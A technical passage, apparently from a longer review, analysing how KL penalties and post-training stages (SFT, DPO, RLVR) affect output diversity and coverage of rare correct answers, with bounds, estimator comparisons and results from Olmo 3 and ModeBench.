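Developers keep a model close to its starting point to limit drift away from ordinary language, over-optimisation of a flawed reward and forgetting of earlier skills, according to *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025). The KL penalty does protect some things, but it does not guarantee coverage, meaning that the model will still give the answers the reference model gave. At β = 0.1, for example, the probability of the tumour answer falls from 0.02 to one in a million.

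### The most that an answer can lose

The case for the penalty rests on the bound that Huang and colleagues noted for rewards between 0 and R. The optimum multiplies each reference probability by e^{r/β}/Z. The numerator is at least 1. Z is an average of such exponentials under the reference model, so it is at most e^{R/β}. Therefore

$$e^{-R/\beta}\;\le\;\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\;\le\;e^{R/\beta}$$

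Nominal support survives, but how much probability an answer keeps depends on β. For R = 1:

| β | Largest factor by which an answer can shrink | Lowest possible probability for an answer that starts at 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 0.007 |
| 0.1 | 22,000 | 9 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 0.01 | 3 × 10⁴³ | 7 × 10⁻⁴⁶ |
| 0.001 | 2 × 10⁴³⁴ | 10⁻⁴³⁶ |

The tumour answer is close to the worst case, because the students give full marks to nearly every other answer the reference model produces. At β = 0.001, the guaranteed minimum is so small that it rounds to zero in double precision.

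*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* relies on this bound to conclude that the penalty prevents mode collapse, but the bound is very weak at the paper's own settings. The paper trains a generator to insert errors into mathematical solutions while a second model learns to catch them. The penalty has a weight of 0.01 and the rewards run from −1 to 1, so the penalty alone would let one output become e²⁰⁰, or about 10⁸⁷, times as likely as another that started out equally likely. The paper also adds an entropy bonus of weight 0.01, which halves the exponent and leaves a factor of about 10⁴³. The paper acknowledges in a remark that the optimum concentrates on the highest-reward outputs as the penalty weakens.

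The upper half of the bound is more useful. At β = 0.1, a reply that the reference model gives once in a billion samples can have a probability of at most about one in 45,000 at the optimum, however high the reward model scores it. This protects against nonsense that happens to score well, but it equally limits correct answers that the reference model hardly ever gives.

### The price of dropping an answer and of adding one

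We can put a price on both kinds of change. Suppose that a set of answers has total probability a under the reference model and μ under the trained one. The cheapest way to make the change is to multiply everything inside the set by one factor and everything outside it by another. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, gives the resulting reverse KL for the set of answers that a checker accepts, and the formula holds for any set:

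$$\kappa(\mu)=\mu\ln\frac{\mu}{a}+(1-\mu)\ln\frac{1-\mu}{1-a}$$

With μ = 0 this becomes −ln(1 − a), which is roughly a when a is small. Dropping an answer of probability 0.02 therefore gives a KL penalty of about 0.02 nats. Swapping a and μ gives the forward KL from the reference model.

| Change in the answer's probability | Reverse KL (nats) | Forward KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 to 0 | 0.020 | infinite |
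| 0.02 to 0.000001 | 0.020 | 0.18 |
| 0.000001 to 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.020 |
| 0.02 to 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| 0.000001 to 0.20 | 2.26 | 0.22 |

The usual penalty is 112 times as large for raising an answer's probability from one in a million to the expert's 0.20 as for removing an answer of probability 0.02. This is partly because the first change moves ten times as much probability. But even when the amounts are equal, as in the second and third rows, the penalty for adding probability is nine times the penalty for removing it.

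Multiplying these KL divergences by β puts them on the same scale as rewards. If the model drops the tumour answer, its average score from the students rises by 0.019 points, about nine times the 0.002 increase in the penalty at β = 0.1. The model stops just short of dropping the answer completely because the slope of κ, the KL divergence added per unit of probability removed, grows as the answer becomes rarer. It grows slowly, since it is the logarithm of the factor by which the answer's odds have fallen. When the answer's probability is one in a million, the slope is about 9.9 nats per unit of probability, which at β = 0.1 roughly balances the students' one-point preference.

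Conversely, suppose the reference model gives the right diagnosis once in a million replies and a perfect reward model gives it the highest reward. For the diagnosis to reach a probability of 0.20, its reward must be 12.4β higher than that of the other answers. At β = 0.1 that is 1.24 points, which is more than the whole range from 0 to 1, so the optimal policy gives it at most 2.2% of the time. At β = 0.01 an advantage of 0.12 points is enough. Weakening the penalty removes a serious obstacle to adding answers and only slightly reduces the protection for answers the model already gave.

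The penalty protects variety of wording much more strongly. Suppose a model always gives the same 100-token reply, and the reference model gives each token a probability of one half. The reverse KL is then 100 ln 2, or 69 nats, so at β = 0.1 the penalty is 6.9 points, more than the model could gain in reward. A model under a fairly strong penalty may therefore phrase its advice in many different ways and still never mention a tumour. At β = 0.001 the penalty for repeating one reply falls to 0.07 points, and the wording could lose its variety too.

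### A small KL divergence allows a large coverage ratio

Developers often monitor the KL divergence during training and treat a low value as evidence that the model has not changed much. By the formula for dropping answers, a policy within ε nats of the reference model can have given up any set of answers whose total reference probability is at most

$$1-e^{-\varepsilon}$$

A limit of 0.31 nats, the distance between the expert and the reference model in the headache example, allows training to remove answers that hold up to 27% of the reference model's probability. A limit of 1 nat allows 63%. At β = 0.1, bounded rewards limit online RLHF to 20 nats, which allows the loss of everything except two billionths. The summarisation models that Song and colleagues trained ended 49 and 69 nats from their reference model. Most of that distance could be harmless changes of wording, but we can't determine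 that from the KL divergence alone. If only one prompt in a hundred describes a morning headache, dropping the tumour answer adds 0.0002 nats to the average over prompts.

The ratio is just as loose in the other direction, where a limit of 0.31 nats allowed a one-in-a-million answer to become 33,000 times as likely. In *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) try small random changes to a model's weights and move towards those that make preferred answers more likely and rejected ones less likely. The version they analyse accepts a step only if the model's reverse KL from the reference model stays below a limit. They prove that the model's performance is then close to the best within the limit, provided that its implied rewards are accurate on pairs of the reference model's answers and that no policy inside the limit has a large coverage ratio.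 They state that the KL limit does not imply this coverage condition, which must be assumed separately. Their practical version replaces the hard limit with smaller steps when a length-normalised estimate of the divergence rises, and they acknowledge that the theorem does not cover this.

A limit on the forward KL loosely restricts how far an answer's probability can fall. If the limit is 0.1 nats on each prompt, the probability of the tumour answer can drop from 0.02 to no lower than about 0.00005. If the limit applies only to an average over many prompts, a single prompt can account for most of the permitted divergence, and the probability can drop much lower.

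### The penalty's best case is a checker that marks correctly

When every correct answer earns 1 and every wrong one 0, no correct answer loses probability at the optimum, because e^{1/β} is the largest multiplier available and Z cannot exceed it. Dymetman shows what the penalty contributes in this setting. If a developer maximises average reward alone, every distribution over correct answers achieves the maximum, including one that repeats a single answer for ever. With a penalty, the optimum is unique. As β approaches zero, it approaches the *filtered model*, which is the reference model with its wrong answers removed:

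$$\pi_{\text{filt}}(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}{A}\ \text{ for correct } y,\qquad 0\ \text{ otherwise}$$

Among all policies that are always correct, the filtered model is the closest to the reference model. Its KL divergence from the reference model is −ln A, where A is the reference model's share of correct answers.

By the same analysis, a value of β means little by itself. To make 90% of answers correct at the optimum, a developer needs β = 0.23 if the reference model is right 10% of the time and β = 0.45 if it is right half the time. Dymetman therefore proposes choosing the target rate and calculating β from it, which requires an estimate of A, the reference model's accuracy.

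All this assumes that the network can represent the optimum. Dymetman argues that it often cannot, and that a weak penalty then pushes training towards a few correct answers. For two policies whose shares of correct answers are μ₁ and μ₂, the difference in the objective is

$$J(\pi_1)-J(\pi_2)=(\mu_1-\mu_2)-\beta\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi_1\|\pi_{\text{ref}})-\mathrm{KL}(\pi_2\|\pi_{\text{ref}})\big]$$

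As β shrinks, a slight advantage in correctness comes to outweigh any loss of variety. One of the paper's examples has five possible answers, three of them correct. The first policy is correct 93% of the time and spreads its correct answers almost exactly as the reference model does. The second is correct 98% of the time but gives one answer in 88% of its replies. We can calculate from the paper's probabilities that the second policy scores higher once β falls below about 0.064. The filtered model would score higher than both, but a network that cannot represent it must learn some other policy, and repeating one correct answer is easy to learn.

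A second example uses a tiny model that writes three-token sequences from a three-token vocabulary. A sequence is correct when its last token equals its first, but the model conditions each token only on the one before it, so it cannot represent the filtered model. At β = 0.2, training put 97% of the probability on the three sequences that repeat one token throughout. At β = 0.1, a single sequence had 97%. The six correct sequences that mix tokens, which have about 49% of the filtered model's probability, had almost none.

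The tiny model could have covered the correct sequences much better. Fitting it to the filtered model by forward KL gave a divergence of 1.0 nats, compared with 6.3 after training with a very weak penalty. But the version fitted by forward KL was correct only 39% of the time, barely more than the 35% it started with. When a network cannot achieve both high coverage and high accuracy, a developer has to decide how much accuracy to give up for coverage.

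It is unclear how much of this applies to large models, which can look back at everything they have written. Dymetman describes the argument as a qualitative prediction. In a version of the toy model that could represent the filtered model, training with a weak penalty still collapsed because the early updates strongly favoured a single sequence. Starting from a solution found under a moderate penalty greatly reduced the collapse, which suggests a developer should weaken the penalty gradually.

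### Penalties as training code computes them

The exact KL divergence is a sum over every possible reply, so training code estimates it from sampled replies. Shah and colleagues compare the two most common estimators. If ρ is the reference model's probability for a sampled token divided by the trained model's, they are

$$K_1=-\ln\rho,\qquad K_3=\rho-1-\ln\rho$$

Both estimators equal the reverse KL on average, and developers often choose K3 because its estimates usually vary less. A developer can subtract the estimate from the reward, so that replies far from the reference model score lower, or add it to the loss and differentiate it directly. Differentiating it directly leaves out part of the gradient, because the software does not differentiate through the sampling of the reply. An estimator with the correct average value can therefore push the model in the wrong direction.

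| Estimator and position | Average effect on the model | Result in training |
|---|---|---|
| K1 in the reward | The intended reverse KL penalty | Stable |
| K1 in the loss | None | Unstable in several runs |
| K3 in the reward | A biased penalty | Partial or complete collapse |
| K3 in the loss | A forward KL penalty on each token | Stable |

K1 in the loss adds noise but has no average effect, whatever the value of β, because the gradient of a log-probability averages to zero over the model's own samples. GRPO popularized K3 in the loss, so many models that developers describe as having a reverse KL penalty were trained with something closer to a forward one.

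The forward KL heavily penalizes dropping rare answers, but the penalty here depends on samples from the trained model. Suppose the tumour answer has fallen to one in a million and the other diagnoses have absorbed its probability. For each of the others, ρ is 0.98, so K1 is 0.020 and K3 is only 0.0002. For the tumour answer, ρ is 20,000 and K3 is about the same. K1 and K3 have the same average, but 99% of K3's average comes from an answer that appears once in a million samples. Until that answer appears, the estimate gives almost no sign that it is missing, and nothing pushes its probability back up.

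Shah and colleagues measured accuracy in their experiments and did not measure coverage. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on competition mathematics, with β between 0.05 and 1. K1 in the reward gave better results than K3 in the loss. For Qwen at β = 0.05, the average relative gain was 6% on mathematics and 19% on college physics, chemistry and biology, which were not part of the training. For Llama, the gain was 16% on mathematics and 4% on the other subjects. Within each stable configuration, a smaller β gave higher accuracy. Someone comparing reverse and forward penalties needs to know which estimator each run used and whether it was in the reward or the loss, because the labels may not describe the penalty each model was trained with.

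### Rehearsing the reference model's own answers

*The Choice of Divergence* draws the missing samples from the reference model, in a method called DPH-RL. Before training, the reference model answers each prompt eight times. If it is right at least six times (seven for the stronger Qwen model), the prompt goes into a preservation set. All other prompts go into an exploration set, where the model trains on the checker's reward with no penalty. On the preservation prompts, the model gets no reward and is only penalized for diverging from the reference model, which the method measures on the reference model's correct answers, stored in advance. With the forward KL, the model in effect keeps imitating those answers. The paper compares this to rehearsal.

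The main experiment trained Llama-3.1-8B to write SQL queries. The Bird benchmark matches the training data, Spider is another SQL benchmark, and the last row gives the average pass@k over six mathematics benchmarks, with k between 8 and 64.

| Score (%) | Starting model | GRPO, no penalty | Reverse KL | DPH-RL, forward KL | DPH-RL, Jensen-Shannon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bird, one attempt | 42.4 | 58.5 | 60.0 | 60.4 | 62.8 |
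| Bird, pass@16 | 75.0 | 67.7 | 71.8 | 71.6 | 72.4 |
| Spider, pass@16 | 93.2 | 80.6 | 80.6 | 85.7 | 84.1 |
| Mathematics, pass@k | 60.4 | 52.4 | 48.5 | 61.0 | 60.2 |

On Bird, the forward penalty did no better than the reverse one at pass@16, and every method in the table stayed below the starting model. The large differences are in skills that training did not target. The model with a reverse KL penalty lost even more of its mathematical ability than the model with no penalty. The penalty was computed only on answers to SQL prompts, so it did not directly constrain how the model does mathematics, but that doesn't explain why it did worse than no penalty. It is also not obvious why rehearsal protected the mathematics, since the preservation prompts were SQL problems too. Perhaps training the model to imitate its old answers kept its weights closer to their starting values.

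GX-Chen and colleagues object that combining a forward penalty with a reward still gives an optimum that concentrates as β shrinks. This objection applies less to DPH-RL, which never combines the two on the same prompt. On prompts with only a divergence, the ideal solution is roughly the filtered model, with all the variety of the reference model's correct answers. The objective protects nothing on prompts that have only a reward, so any benefit there has to come through the weights that all prompts share. The objection still applies to using a forward penalty as a general substitute for the reverse one, and these results don't refute it.

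They also leave open whether the choice of divergence matters most, because DPH-RL differs from the reverse KL baseline in both its formula and the source of its samples. Under the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which compares each distribution with the average of the two, dropping an answer of probability 0.02 adds only 0.007 nats of penalty, a third of what reverse KL adds. Yet the Jensen-Shannon version protected the model about as well as the forward KL version did, which suggests that the stored answers accounted for much of the protection. A run with a reverse KL penalty on the same preservation prompts would help settle the question.

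Rehearsing more prompts preserved more of the starting model's pass@16. When the whole training set was used for both exploration and preservation, pass@16 on Bird rose to 76.6%, slightly above the starting model, but accuracy on one attempt fell to 57.4%, below GRPO. The paper recommends rehearsing only the prompts that the reference model solves in all eight of eight attempts. These made up 8% of the data, and rehearsing them gave a pass@16 of 73.5% and an accuracy of 61.4% on one attempt.

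For the patient with headaches, the checker determines which answers are stored for rehearsal. If it marks the tumour answer as wrong, the model never rehearses it. Even if it marks the answer as correct, eight samples from the reference model have only a 15% chance of including it. Across many similar patients, about one stored answer in fifty would name a tumour. That could be enough to keep the model giving the diagnosis at its old rate of 0.02, but rehearsal can't raise the rate to the expert's 0.20.

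### Matching a target within each group

*Beyond Mode Collapse* tries to get the benefits of a forward KL without any samples from outside the policy. Its method, Distribution-Matching Policy Optimization (DMPO), adds a second loss to GRPO. For each group of sampled answers, DMPO sets a target share and a current share:

$$p_i=\frac{e^{r_i/\alpha}}{\sum_j e^{r_j/\alpha}},\qquad q_i=\frac{e^{\phi_i}}{\sum_j e^{\phi_j}}$$

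Here φ_i is the average log-probability per token of answer i. The loss is the mean squared difference between p and q. The forward KL would be the more natural choice, but its gradient can become very large when some q_i is close to zero.

The tests used problems such as finding a short tour of many cities, where few of the many valid solutions are good. The score compares each solution with that of a conventional solver and counts invalid ones as zero. DMPO scored 43.9% on problems in text and 43.1% on problems with images, compared with 40.1% and 38.4% for GRPO. On mathematics, DMPO averaged 44.5%, compared with 42.5% for GRPO. On other visual reasoning tasks, the difference was 0.3 percentage points.

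These gains are in the quality of solutions, and the paper gives little direct evidence about how varied the solutions are. The entropy of the model's output, a measure of how spread out its choices are, ended lower with DMPO than with GRPO. The paper interprets this as confident reasoning that still follows diverse strategies. It could equally mean that DMPO found better solutions and then concentrated on them.

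The paper concludes that a policy with zero matching loss gives answers in proportion to e^{r/α}, but the loss constrains only each answer's average log-probability per token, not the probability of sampling the whole answer. For two 400-token answers with average log-probabilities of −0.3 and −0.5, the shares q differ by a factor of 1.2, while the actual probabilities differ by a factor of e⁸⁰, or more than 10³⁴. The matching loss can therefore be nearly zero even when the model will, in practice, never produce one of the answers.

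The target is also quite flat. With α near 1, as the paper recommends, a perfect answer among 15 worthless ones gets a target share of only about 15%, so the method depends on the GRPO term to favour good answers. Without that term, DMPO scored 38.5% on the problems with images, practically the same as GRPO alone. The target also covers only the sampled group, so DMPO can slow the loss of an answer that still turns up regularly but cannot bring back one that has stopped appearing.

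### Training without a penalty

Some developers have stopped using the penalty for reasoning tasks. Dymetman cites two such recipes from 2025, including DAPO, a widely used variant of GRPO, and reports the rationale that the penalty is too conservative for long chains of thought. The penalty values above support part of that argument. Training a reasoning model requires making rare correct solutions common, and a reverse KL penalty penalizes that change most.

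Without the penalty, the objective also scores a model that always gives the same correct answer as highly as one that gives many different correct answers. How much of the reference model's variety remains then depends on how small the updates are and when the developer stops training. In the SQL experiments in *The Choice of Divergence*, DAPO, which omits the penalty, got 60.0% on Bird in one attempt, the same as training with a reverse KL penalty. At pass@16, DAPO got 69.0% on Bird, against 71.8% with the penalty, and 76.7% on Spider, against 80.6%. The penalty prevented nearly half of DAPO's loss of coverage on Bird and about a quarter of its loss on Spider. On mathematics, DAPO scored higher, with 52.6% against 48.5% with the penalty.

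A penalty can still be worth using to keep training stable. Large training runs are often asynchronous, so the model learns from replies written by versions of itself that are several updates old. Shah and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on arithmetic puzzles with delays of 5, 10 and 20 updates. Without a penalty, training became unstable. With β at only 0.005, K1 in the reward and K3 in the loss both kept it stable.

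Shah and colleagues also note that regularly resetting the reference policy can close the performance gap between training with a KL penalty and training without one. Each reset makes the current model the new reference model, which further weakens the guarantee on coverage. The bound then applies only relative to the newest reference model, so the permitted drops in an answer's probability multiply across resets. With β = 0.1, an answer's probability can fall by a factor of 22,000 between one reset and the next, and by a factor of about 10⁴³ over ten rounds. Once an answer has become rare in the new reference model, the penalty also discourages the model from making it more likely again.

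## Where in training diversity is lost

The KL penalty keeps a model close to its reference model, so it cannot preserve answers the reference model no longer gives. Developers usually make the reference model by *supervised fine-tuning* (SFT), which trains a pretrained base model to imitate example answers. SFT can also make the model stop giving some answers. To see where the losses occur, researchers save the model after each stage, sample several answers to the same prompts, and measure how much the answers vary.

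These measurements are only indirect evidence of coverage gaps, because none compares the model with an expert. Diversity can fall because a model makes fewer mistakes, and it can stay high even if the model stops giving a rare diagnosis.

### Four ways to measure diversity

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, use four metrics. The simplest counts *n-grams*, which are runs of n consecutive tokens. If a set of answers contains T n-grams, U of them distinct, then *expectation-adjusted distinct n-grams* (EAD) divides U by the number of distinct items that T random draws from a vocabulary of size V would produce on average:

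$$\mathrm{EAD}_n=\frac{U}{V\left[1-\left(\frac{V-1}{V}\right)^{T}\right]}$$

EAD adjusts for length because long answers inevitably repeat words. It measures only wording, so sixteen paraphrases of "it is probably stress" can score high.

The second metric uses Sentence-BERT (SBERT), a network that turns each answer into a vector e, with similar vectors for texts of similar meaning. Diversity is the average cosine distance between the vectors of K answers:

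$$D=1-\frac{2}{K(K-1)}\sum_{i<j}\cos(e_i,e_j)$$

Two replies to the same patient may share most of their content and differ only in the diagnosis, so the distance between them is small. If the cosine is 1 when two headache replies name the same diagnosis and 0.8 when they name different ones, the expert scores 0.137 on average. A model that names the three other diagnoses equally often and never mentions a tumour scores almost the same, 0.133.

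The *Vendi score* converts the same cosines into an effective number of different answers. If λ_i are the eigenvalues of the matrix of cosines divided by K, then

$$\mathrm{VS}=\exp\Big(-\sum_i\lambda_i\ln\lambda_i\Big)$$

The Vendi score is 1 when all answers are identical and K when all their vectors are at right angles. If eight replies name a tension headache and eight name a tumour, and the cosine between the two groups' vectors is 0.8, the score is only 1.4. A set of answers can therefore score close to 1 even when they differ in a way that matters a great deal to the patient.

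The last metric uses a classifier for *natural language inference* (NLI), which estimates whether one sentence implies or contradicts another. The similarity of two answers is the probability of implication minus that of contradiction, and diversity is 1 minus the average similarity. Values above 1 mean that contradictions outweigh implications. This metric could detect that "you only need rest" conflicts with "you need a scan". However, Karouzos and colleagues compare answers sentence by sentence in order, so two replies that make the same points in different orders may look unrelated. The score also cannot distinguish a reasonable difference of opinion from incoherence.

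### An early comparison of SFT and RLHF

Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, trained LLaMA 7B, an early Meta model, to summarise Reddit posts. They used supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on about 120,000 posts with summaries, then trained a reward model on 64,000 human comparisons and ran reinforcement learning with β = 0.05. For each of 500 posts, they sampled 16 summaries each from the SFT and RLHF models.

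The RLHF model's summaries of the same post were much less varied as measured by EAD and SBERT, but not by NLI. The largest model in OPT, another Meta family, had an SBERT score of 0.45 after SFT and 0.06 after RLHF. Summaries of different posts stayed almost as varied as before. The RLHF models also wrote better summaries, including of news articles, which they had not trained on. In initial tests on general instructions, Kirk and colleagues found no meaningful difference in diversity, possibly because their metrics suit short texts. The main result therefore covers only summaries.

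Kirk and colleagues also varied β from 0.01 to 1. A stronger penalty made the summaries of each post less varied and generally worse, although they had expected it to preserve variety at some cost in quality. This is hard to reconcile with the closed-form optimum, which approaches the SFT model as β grows. Training probably ended some way from the optimum, but they do not explain why. But d'Aliberti and colleagues did find the expected trade-off when they strengthened the penalty for a small Qwen model on problems with several correct solutions, with more variety and lower accuracy.

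Kirk and colleagues compared RLHF with SFT but not with the base model, so their study cannot show how much diversity SFT had already removed. *Attributing Model Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* measured each step in a controlled series of models. It found that the supervised and reward-based steps affect the variety of next-token predictions differently from the variety of whole outputs.

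### Olmo 3, stage by stage

The most detailed evidence comes from Olmo 3, a family of open models for which the Allen Institute for AI released a checkpoint after every training stage. Karouzos and colleagues tested the base model and twelve checkpoints from three lineages, all with 7 billion parameters. They sampled 16 answers per prompt from each on 15 tasks, including mathematics, programming, summaries, stories and contested questions.

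The Think lineage went through SFT on about 2.3 million examples of written reasoning, all produced by two other models, and then through DPO and RLVR. The Instruct lineage went through the same three stages, but its data came from more sources and contained no written reasoning. The six RL-Zero models went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning. The table gives changes in SBERT diversity as percentages of the base model's score, averaged over the tasks.

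| Lineage | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Retained at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62% | −4% | +4% | 38% |
| Instruct | −38% | −23% | −5% | 34% |
| RL-Zero | skipped | skipped | −7% | 93% |

In the Think lineage, nearly all the loss of diversity happened before preference tuning began. Even a penalty that completely prevented the model from moving away from the SFT model could have preserved only the 38% of diversity that was left.

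DPO removed about 11% of the diversity that Think still had after SFT, but 37% of what Instruct still had. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that DPO removed little from Think because SFT had left little to remove. This explains only part of the difference, because DPO also removed a smaller share of what was left. The two models' preference data also differed, with Instruct's including longer conversations and pairs judged by a GPT model.

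Diversity fell more in meaning than in wording. The average Vendi score fell from about 3.4 to 1.8. For stories, Think's SBERT score fell from 0.54 to 0.20 while its EAD rose from 0.23 to 0.80, so its stories became more similar in meaning even though their wording became more varied. A judge model still preferred stories from the final Think and Instruct models over those from the base model more than 97% of the time.

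Some of the largest losses were on value-laden questions. On PRISM, a set of prompts that includes contested topics, both lineages kept only 22% of the base model's diversity. On TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions, Think kept 21% and Instruct 33%. Karouzos and colleagues argue that two teacher models cannot represent the range of views that such questions call for. However, Think kept only 20% on XSum, a news summarisation task that hardly calls for a range of views.

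Think's NLI score fell only from 1.09 to 1.04 on PRISM and rose from 0.97 to 0.99 on TruthfulQA. Its answers still contradicted one another about as often, even though they had become more alike in content and phrasing. Karouzos and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot determine which perspectives disappeared, or whether the remaining contradictions reflect real differences of view. The result closest to direct evidence of a coverage gap is on TruthfulQA, where the share of questions with at least one correct answer among 16 fell from 28.5% for the base model to 19.3% for Think.

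The RL-Zero models may have retained 93% of their diversity partly because they had changed very little. On GSM8K, a set of arithmetic word problems, they got 50% to 61% right in one attempt, compared with 56% for the base model and 93% for Think. Two of them improved a lot at the skill they were trained in, with different effects on diversity. One learned to follow instructions that a program can check. Its score on the IFEval benchmark rose from 45% to 60%, and the SBERT diversity of its correct answers rose from 0.33 to 0.37. The other, a coding model with extra training, went from 2% to 67% on the HumanEval benchmark. Its correct programs were less varied than the base model's (0.07 against 0.12), although the base model solved too few problems for a firm comparison. Reinforcement learning can therefore improve a base model without making its correct answers less varied, but this is not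 guaranteed.

### Removed errors and narrowing among correct answers

On six tasks with checkable answers, Karouzos and colleagues computed SBERT diversity for all 16 answers and for the correct ones alone. If most of the base model's variety came from its mistakes, only the diversity among all answers should fall much. The table compares the base model with the final Instruct model. The last column is the fall among correct answers divided by the fall among all answers.

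| Task | All answers | Correct answers only | Share of the fall that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 0.349 → 0.154 | 0.333 → 0.155 | 91% |
| Algebra (MATH) | 0.146 → 0.057 | 0.119 → 0.057 | 70% |
| Arithmetic (GSM8K) | 0.172 → 0.078 | 0.135 → 0.074 | 65% |
| Short programs (MBPP) | 0.291 → 0.069 | 0.196 → 0.058 | 62% |
| Geometry (MATH) | 0.198 → 0.101 | 0.145 → 0.087 | 60% |
| Programs (HumanEval) | 0.411 → 0.093 | 0.123 → 0.091 | 10% |

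The paper's text gives somewhat different shares, including 83% for IFEval and only 38% for MBPP. In both sets of figures, the kind of variety lost depends on the task. On HumanEval, almost all the lost variety was in wrong programs, as the main hypothesis of *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* would predict, but on IFEval most of it was among answers that met the requirements.

The split can bias the comparison between the base model and the trained model. Comparing correct answers requires at least two of them, so the base model's average leaves out problems it rarely solves, while the trained model's average includes many of them. This biases the comparison if correct solutions to hard problems are naturally more or less varied than correct solutions to easy ones.

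Narrowing among correct answers makes majority voting less helpful, even when every answer reaches the same number. Majority voting, a common way to improve accuracy, takes the most frequent of 16 sampled answers. It raised the base model's GSM8K score from 56% to 80% but did almost nothing for Think, whose score was already 93%. Think's higher starting score explains only part of this difference. On algebra, an RL-Zero model and a version of Think without written reasoning both solved about 49% of problems in one attempt. Majority voting added about 15 percentage points for the RL-Zero model and 7 for the Think version, whose correct answers were less than half as varied.

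To make this split for the patient with headaches, someone must first decide which diagnoses are reasonable. If students decided, they would count the tumour answer as an error, and losing it would look like an improvement in quality.

### Correct solutions that a program can tell apart

SBERT distances do not reveal whether two correct answers are different solutions or the same solution in different words. The checking programs that d'Aliberti and colleagues wrote do make this distinction. Their benchmark, ModeBench, covers graph colouring, arithmetic puzzles, Python programs, algebra, and choosing ingredients under constraints. If q_c is the share of correct answers that use solution c, the main metric is

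$$\mathrm{PCMD}=1-\sum_c q_c^2$$

*Pairwise correct-mode diversity* (PCMD) is the probability that two correct answers, drawn at random, use different solutions. Unlike PCMD, a count of distinct correct answers tends to rise as a model becomes more accurate, even if the model increasingly favours one solution.

PCMD fell in 14 of the 15 comparisons before and after RLVR described earlier. The removal of errors cannot explain those falls, because PCMD ignores wrong answers. Narrowing can also continue after accuracy has almost stopped improving. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) found that 15 further passes through the training data raised single-attempt accuracy only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

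d'Aliberti and colleagues also tested seven leading models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. On the first three of the benchmark's five difficulty levels, these models answered 99% of questions correctly but had an average PCMD of only 0.23. The most varied model with fewer than 2 billion parameters scored 0.57, although it answered only 27% of its questions correctly. More sampling helped very little. The Python problems had several hundred known solutions on average, and GPT-5.6 Sol found between one and four of them in 512 attempts. Combining answers from two different models covered more solutions than either model did alone, because different models had settled on different solutions.

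PCMD is a limited measure of coverage because rare solutions hardly affect it. If an expert accepted every diagnosis in the headache example except medication overuse, the reference model's PCMD would be 0.47, and dropping the tumour answer would lower it only to 0.44. PCMD also treats all correct solutions as equally valuable. That is reasonable for graph colourings, where one valid answer is usually as good as another, but a tension headache and a tumour need different treatment.

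### Method, data or answer format

Researchers have blamed the loss of diversity on the training method, the data and the format in which models answer. The format is the easiest to test. Think models write out their reasoning before they answer, which could in principle make all 16 answers more similar. To test this, Karouzos and colleagues gave the models an empty reasoning section and made them answer directly.

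They report that removing the reasoning restored no diversity on any task, but their figures support this only for the 12 tasks other than summarisation. On those tasks, the final Think model's average SBERT score was 0.118 both with and without reasoning, while accuracy fell without it, from 93% to 75% on GSM8K, for example. On summaries, diversity clearly rose, from 0.16 to 0.32 for Reddit posts and from 0.09 to 0.22 for CNN and Daily Mail articles. Some of this increase probably came from bad summaries, since the share of CNN and Daily Mail summaries that a judge preferred to the reference summary fell from 98% to 50%.

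So for most tasks, writing out the reasoning does not cause the narrowing. The test cannot rule out that training on answers in this format caused it, because emptying the reasoning section does not change the weights.

Karouzos and colleagues think the data best explain when diversity disappears. There is good theoretical reason to take this seriously, because SFT minimises the forward KL from the training answers to the model. With enough data and a flexible enough network, the model therefore reproduces the proportions in those answers. If neither teacher ever suggests a tumour, a model that imitates them perfectly won't either. If they suggest it as often as the expert does, SFT should preserve that frequency.

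However, comparing the two lineages does not isolate the effect of having more teachers. Instruct's SFT started from the Think model that had already been through SFT, so the −38% in the table combines Think's loss with a partial recovery during further training. Instruct's data also left out the written reasoning and added examples of calling external functions. Each lineage was trained only once, and on two of the 15 tasks Instruct was less varied than Think after SFT. Karouzos and colleagues infer from the similar final scores that data affect the timing of the loss more than its eventual size, but the scores could also be similar because the lineages share ancestry.

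Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, come closer to separating the effect of the training method from that of the data. They trained models on questions about everyday decisions, each with two reasonable answers reflecting opposite cultural values, such as individualism and collectivism. The training favored one side, using SFT for three models, DPO for GPT-4.1 mini and RLHF for Llama 3.1. Under every method, the models increasingly defaulted to that side, even on topics left out of training. More training steps or a weaker KL penalty strengthened the effect. One-sided data can therefore narrow a model's answers whichever method is used. The experiment does not show which method narrows them most, because Dierking and colleagues had no common scale for the strength of training.

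Think's diversity recovered slightly during reinforcement learning, but this does not happen in every model. *I've Seen How This Goes* (2026) measured diversity by how surprising each answer is to a language model that has already read the previous ones. In OLMo 2 7B, the predecessor of Olmo 3, diversity fell after SFT, again after DPO and again after RLVR.

The data and the method probably both reduce diversity. The examples and rewards determine which answers lose probability, and the exponential factor in the closed-form optimum magnifies small preferences. SFT has no such factor, but it can remove as much diversity if its examples are narrow.

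A cleaner experiment would fine-tune copies of one base model on the same prompts, some with answers from two teachers and others with answers from twenty. All the answers would have the same format and similar length, and every copy would then go through the same preference tuning. If the prompts included cases like the morning headaches, the researchers could also count how often each copy names a tumour after each stage and compare the counts with a neurologist's answers.

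## Whether reinforcement learning reaches answers the starting model almost never gives

The narrowing in Olmo 3 would matter less if reinforcement learning could later find the lost answers by itself. Suppose a developer corrects the reward so that the tumour answer earns full marks, but the starting model gives that answer only once in a million replies. Researchers disagree about whether training can then make the answer common. They have mostly studied this with mathematics and programming problems, because a program can check the answers.

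### Why an answer that never appears teaches nothing

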